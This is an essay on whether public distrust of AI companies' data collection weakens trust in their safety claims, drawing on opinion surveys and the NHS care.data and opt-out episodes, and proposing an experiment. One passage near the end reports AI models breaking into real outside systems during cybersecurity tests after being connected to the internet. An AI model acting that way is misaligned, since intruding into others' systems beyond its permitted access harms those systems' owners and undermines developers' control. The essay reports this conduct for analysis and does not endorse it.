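Suppose the illustrator learns that a developer trained on her heron illustration without asking. The same developer announces that its newest chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon. The more often dishonest companies take data without asking, compared with honest ones, the less she should believe the announcement.

Suppose a website owner is 80 per cent sure that an AI company is honest about safety. If 90 per cent of honest companies and all dishonest ones train on data without asking, learning that this company did so should lower her confidence only to 78 per cent, because nearly every developer does the same. If she instead learned that the company ignored a refusal in her robots.txt file, which 20 per cent of honest companies and 70 per cent of dishonest ones would do, her confidence should fall from 80 to 53 per cent. The figures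 are invented, but the example suggests that overriding a refusal is much stronger evidence of bad faith than failing to ask.

People may not separate their trust in AI companies over data from their trust in them over safety. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the AIMS survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. Respondents rated their trust in AI companies and answered whether the creators of language models put safety over profits and whether developers could control every version of their AI. The answers correlated closely enough for the researchers to average them into one score. Judging by the reported average, "no" outnumbered "yes" by about 27 percentage points on the question about safety and profits. The correlation fits the idea that people form one overall opinion of AI companies, so a data scandal could also reduce belief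 in their safety claims. But the survey included no question about training data, so it doesn't show that data practices shape that opinion.

Trust in institutions does not carry over to AI in any simple way either. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The best predictor by far was whether people thought science and technology make the world better. Given one person with each view of AI, the statistical model correctly identified which was which 77 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent without the science question. Confidence in business went with a favourable view of AI, but confidence in government sometimes went with an unfavourable one.

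Flanders and Nungsari describe two reasons people may welcome AI. They may trust institutions to govern it, or they may distrust human officials and prefer to deal with a machine. The survey could not distinguish these reasons because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace an institution. If the second reason is common, a scandal that made people more cynical about institutions could lead some of them to rely more on AI. That would be bad for safety if the AI did not deserve that reliance.

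### The case of care.data

Nobody has yet followed a dispute over AI training data to its end and measured the damage to safety. The closest observed case is care.data, a plan to collect the records that England's general practitioners (GPs) hold about their patients. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) describes how a 2012 act gave a new public body the power to obtain identifiable records, and how GPs' contracts with the National Health Service obliged them to hand the records over unless a patient opted out. The collection was to be monthly and cover most routine consultations. Its aims included better care, more openness and economic growth through research.

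The care.data scheme was lawful, but NHS England, which ran it, informed patients badly. It sent a leaflet to households instead of individual patients, and many people could have mistaken it for junk mail. The leaflet named the scheme only in a web address, explained the benefits but not the risks, didn't make clear who would see the data, and came without an opt-out form. Doctors got no extra time or money to discuss the scheme with patients.

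Within weeks, objections from patients and doctors led NHS England (2014) to postpone the start from April to the autumn. It said that patients needed more time to learn about the benefits and their right to object, and promised to work with doctors' organisations on better information and to try the system in a few volunteer practices first. The national collection never began, and NHS England closed the programme in July 2016 after a review by Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data. The official reason, in the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, was that the choice she proposed for patients went further than the one planned for care.data.

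Carter and colleagues explain the failure with the idea of a social licence, the continuing acceptance a project needs from the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. The idea comes partly from the sociology of professions and partly from industries such as Australian mining, where a company that obeys the law but loses public approval can face delays and new restrictions.

They think care.data lacked a social licence for three reasons. First, it gave patients too few signs that they could trust it. Earlier research had found that people rarely study the details of a consent form and instead judge whether the whole enterprise seems safe and well meant, so a poor leaflet did more damage than its missing facts alone would suggest. Second, the scheme broke with patients' expectations of their doctors, to whom they had spoken in confidence. Vezyridis and Timmons make a related argument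 in *Understanding the care.data conundrum*, using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Third, patients could doubt that the scheme served the public, because its aims mixed research with economic growth and it was unclear which companies would get the data.

Carter and colleagues did not survey patients, so their account cannot show which of these reasons mattered most. It does explain how a lawful scheme with an opt-out could still fail. In their view, a social licence does not require everyone to agree, but it does require two-way communication, no exploitation, and service of the public good under rules that hold data users to account. Scotland kept its existing laws, consulted the public and chose between consent, anonymisation and official authorisation according to the risks of each project. The University of Edinburgh (2021) adds that organisers must keep earning the licence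 and can lose it.

An opt-out for AI training meets none of the three conditions by itself. A model's owner can offer one without starting a conversation with contributors, sharing any gains with them, or making the model serve anyone except the owner's customers.

### The opt-outs of 2021

In May 2021 the government tried again with a new plan for GP records. Patients in England could already use a single national opt-out to keep their records from being used for research and planning. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June, which raised the share of patients who had opted out from 2.77 to 4.97 per cent. Computer Weekly's *Over a million opt out of NHS data-sharing* links the surge to coverage in the mainstream press. The opt-out had existed for three years, so many people evidently learned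 of it, or of a reason to use it, from journalists.

NHS Digital, the body responsible, paused the plan. According to the NCPC Alliance's *Patient Update*, the minister promised that collection would not start until patients could have their uploaded data deleted, officials had cleared the backlog of opt-outs, researchers had a secure system to work in, and the public knew more about the scheme. Distrust led to stronger safeguards, including an effective right to withdraw, which people who opt out of AI training still lack.

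The share of people who had opted out was 5.40 per cent in January 2024, according to Tazare and colleagues, and 5.62 per cent in May 2026. This may mean that distrust persisted, or only that few people go back to withdraw an opt-out.

It is hard to say how much harm the refusals did. Researchers use these health records to check the safety of medicines, among other things. Tazare and colleagues calculated how opt-outs would affect a hypothetical study of ten million adults with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. The chance would fall to 78 per cent if 5 per cent of people opted out at random, and to 71 per cent if 20 per cent did. It would be worse if people with particular conditions opted out more often, because the remaining records could then show links between illnesses that do not exist. Refusals by reputable websites can skew training data in a similar way.

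The campaign group medConfidential replies in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that if opt-outs had made a material difference, researchers using the pandemic data would have "shouted any such findings from the rooftops". The lack of such findings is fair evidence against a large distortion, but weaker evidence against small or local ones, because researchers never see the missing records and so cannot easily compare them with the rest. Opt-out rates also differed between areas. At the end of June 2021 the rate was 2.31 per cent in Doncaster and 11.35 per cent in Oldham.

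Opting out is also a poor measure of distrust. The research and advocacy group Understanding Patient Data surveyed 1,279 UK adults in May 2026 for its *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026). It found that 27 per cent thought they had opted out, nearly five times the official rate, so most of them were probably mistaken. Of this group, 64 per cent were confident that the NHS protects their data well, compared with 52 per cent of everyone surveyed. Because these answers mainly describe people who believe they are protected, they are weak evidence that those who actually opt out are careful rather than hostile.

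People also withdraw where they can, even when doing so doesn't affect what they object to. A third of respondents remembered news about Palantir, an American company that supplies the NHS with a data platform. Of these, 41 per cent said the news made them more likely to opt out, and 29 per cent said it did not. But the National Data Guardian explains that the opt-out does not currently apply to that platform, because the NHS uses it only to support patients' care. So opting out over Palantir withholds records from medical researchers without affecting the platform. Similarly, people angry about AI training might refuse to share their conversations with safety researchers, who need their agreement, while commercial crawlers kept collecting data without it.

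### How far the comparison holds

The records at stake in England were confidential, while most training text came from public web pages. Chatbot conversations are a closer match.

NHS England could also stop before it had collected anything, whereas developers have already trained their models on most contributors' work.

Another difference is that others could object on patients' behalf. Doctors held the records, their professional bodies spoke to the press, and ministers had to answer to Parliament. The illustrator has no one in a doctor's position to control crawlers' access to her portfolio. Companies that block crawlers for their customers, such as Cloudflare, come closest to filling that role.

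The biggest difference is that people in England withheld data from the same scheme they distrusted, whereas for AI, distrust over data would have to spread to something else, such as a developer's statement about biological weapons. The English case offers some evidence against such spread. Two years after the pause, Caldicott's review found that the public still broadly trusted the NHS with confidential data. But the NHS had a lot of goodwill, and AI companies cannot count on the same forgiveness. In June 2026, 63 per cent of British adults felt positive about the NHS and 29 per cent felt positive about AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026).

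### Refusing to use AI

The same survey of 2,055 adults found that 42 per cent deliberately limit how much they use AI. The most common reason, chosen by 29 per cent, was concern about "data privacy, security and compliance". If the 29 per cent is a share of the people who limit their use, it represents about 12 per cent of all the adults surveyed. The word "compliance" suggests that some of them were thinking about their employer's rules on what staff may type into a chatbot, which is a very different concern from objecting to the use of the heron. Seventy per cent said it would be hard or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

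American figures point the same way but suggest that privacy is not what separates users from non-users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 per cent in February and March to 21 per cent in June and July. In the later survey, 69 per cent expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years and 6 per cent expected it to help, the worst balance of any of the 13 areas covered across the two surveys. The share expecting harm was almost the same among heavy users (69 per cent) and people who had not used AI at all (68 per cent), whereas non-users should be more worried if privacy were driving many people away.

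People who use chatbots less may still cooperate on safety. Those who avoid chatbots can't report dangerous answers, but they are also less exposed to them. None of these surveys covered whether people would report a fault, believe a warning or take part in safety research.

### Pressure for stricter rules

The AIMS survey has the most direct evidence on whether distrust leads people to want stricter rules. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and for banning sentient AI, AI smarter than humans, and the data centres needed to train it. They estimated how support differed between people with more and less trust, controlling for age, politics and similar factors. The table gives these differences in standard deviations. The last two columns also control for how dangerous people think AI is.

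| One standard deviation more trust in | Slowing AI | Bans | Slowing AI, same perceived danger | Bans, same perceived danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| AI products | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |

People who trust AI companies less are more willing to slow AI down. They are also more willing to ban advanced systems, but this link disappears among people who think AI is equally dangerous. Distrust may make AI seem more dangerous and so make bans more attractive, or people who already think AI is dangerous may distrust the companies that build it. A single survey is not enough to determine which explanation is right, and opinions may have changed in the three years since.

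Trust in government works in the opposite direction, and people who distrust companies tend to distrust government too. If the links in the first two columns were causal, a data scandal that lowered trust in companies by one standard deviation and trust in government by half as much would raise support for slowing AI by about 0.15 and leave support for bans almost unchanged. If it lowered both equally, support for slowing would barely rise and support for bans would fall. A scandal in which the government appeared to side with developers, for example by loosening copyright law for them, might produce cynicism instead of pressure. The government score also includes beliefs about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Using only the direct question about trust shrinks the link with both policies to 0.09.

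Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, though fewer than half trust it to do so well. In the 2025 Ipsos survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the 30 countries surveyed, where the average was 54 per cent. In a Pew survey in spring 2025, 44 per cent said the government could regulate AI effectively. Yet in an Annenberg survey in mid-2026, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 per cent said it had done too much.

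Whether such pressure improves safety depends on what it is directed at. Annenberg found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between its two 2026 surveys, while the share wanting more regulation hardly changed. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opponents of data centres chose from a list of three reasons, and 72 per cent picked electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. The list did not include the safety of the models, so the poll can't show how many opponents were concerned about it. Politicians could easily respond with cheaper electricity rather than safer models.

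A levy for artists or a register of opt-outs could similarly satisfy people angry about training data without anyone testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. Some data rules could also improve safety, since a regulator who can inspect training data for copyright can also look for dangerous material. Slowing development would give testers more time, though if only the more careful companies slowed down, others might overtake them. Distrust makes stricter rules more likely, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it makes them better targeted.

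### Jobs, break-ins and other causes

Much of the distrust may have nothing to do with data collection. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent, while the share who thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI stayed at about 76 per cent. Worry about jobs is therefore a more plausible explanation than secrecy for why opinion has worsened, although the two trends may not be causally linked. The share who trusted the information AI provides most or almost all of the time also stayed at 21 per cent, so people can grow more afraid of AI's effects without trusting its answers less.

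In the Annenberg figures, more people expected harm to privacy and data security (69 per cent) than to employment (58 per cent). But "privacy and data security" covers hacking, leaks and surveillance as well as training, so someone who fears that a criminal will use AI to empty her bank account would give the same answer as the illustrator.

Since these surveys, people have had a more direct reason to doubt developers on safety. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that some of their models had also got into other companies' systems during tests. These incidents are evidence of how well a company controls its models, whereas taking someone's drawing for training data is at best indirect evidence of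 that.

All the surveys described here ended before the first of these disclosures, so the break-ins cannot explain the distrust the surveys recorded. The timing also limits what the surveys can show about the present. Distrust over data might now add little to the doubts people already have, or the break-ins might make people more likely to see the taking of data as part of a pattern.

### Separating the effect of data practices

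An experiment could separate these causes by varying them independently. Flanders and Nungsari propose a similar experiment, which would keep the AI's technical abilities the same while varying who runs it, who owns it, who benefits and how much human oversight it has. Their list does not include where the training data came from, but researchers could add it.

Each participant would read about one invented developer. Three details would vary at random:

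- whether it trained only with permission, obeyed opt-outs, or ignored them;
- whether its products had replaced workers;
- whether its model had broken into an outside system during a test.

Each detail varies separately across the 12 versions, so the same participants can supply the estimates for data, jobs and break-ins. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two data practices would require about 700 people per practice, or 2,100 in all.

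The study would need to measure all three routes. Participants could rate how far they believe the developer's statement that its chatbot will not help make a weapon, with half of them also told that a government institute had confirmed it. If bad data practices lowered belief only when nobody else had confirmed the company's statement, independent testing would remedy that part of the problem. To measure cooperation, the researchers could invite people to join a real panel that reports dangerous chatbot answers and count who signs up, since people may say they would help and then not do so. To measure pressure, they could ask participants to divide ten points between paying contributors, testing models, limiting data centres and leaving companies alone. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

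Studies of invented companies can't reproduce the effect of years of real news, but researchers could use the shared training signal to study real ones. Microsoft plans to start honouring it in February 2027, while Meta has made no commitment. Researchers could interview the same people before and after that date, as Annenberg did when it re-interviewed 93 per cent of its earlier respondents. In between, they could tell a random half which companies now honour the signal, since most people will never otherwise hear about a line in robots.txt. News of another break-in would reach both halves, so the difference between them would still come from what one half had been told about data.
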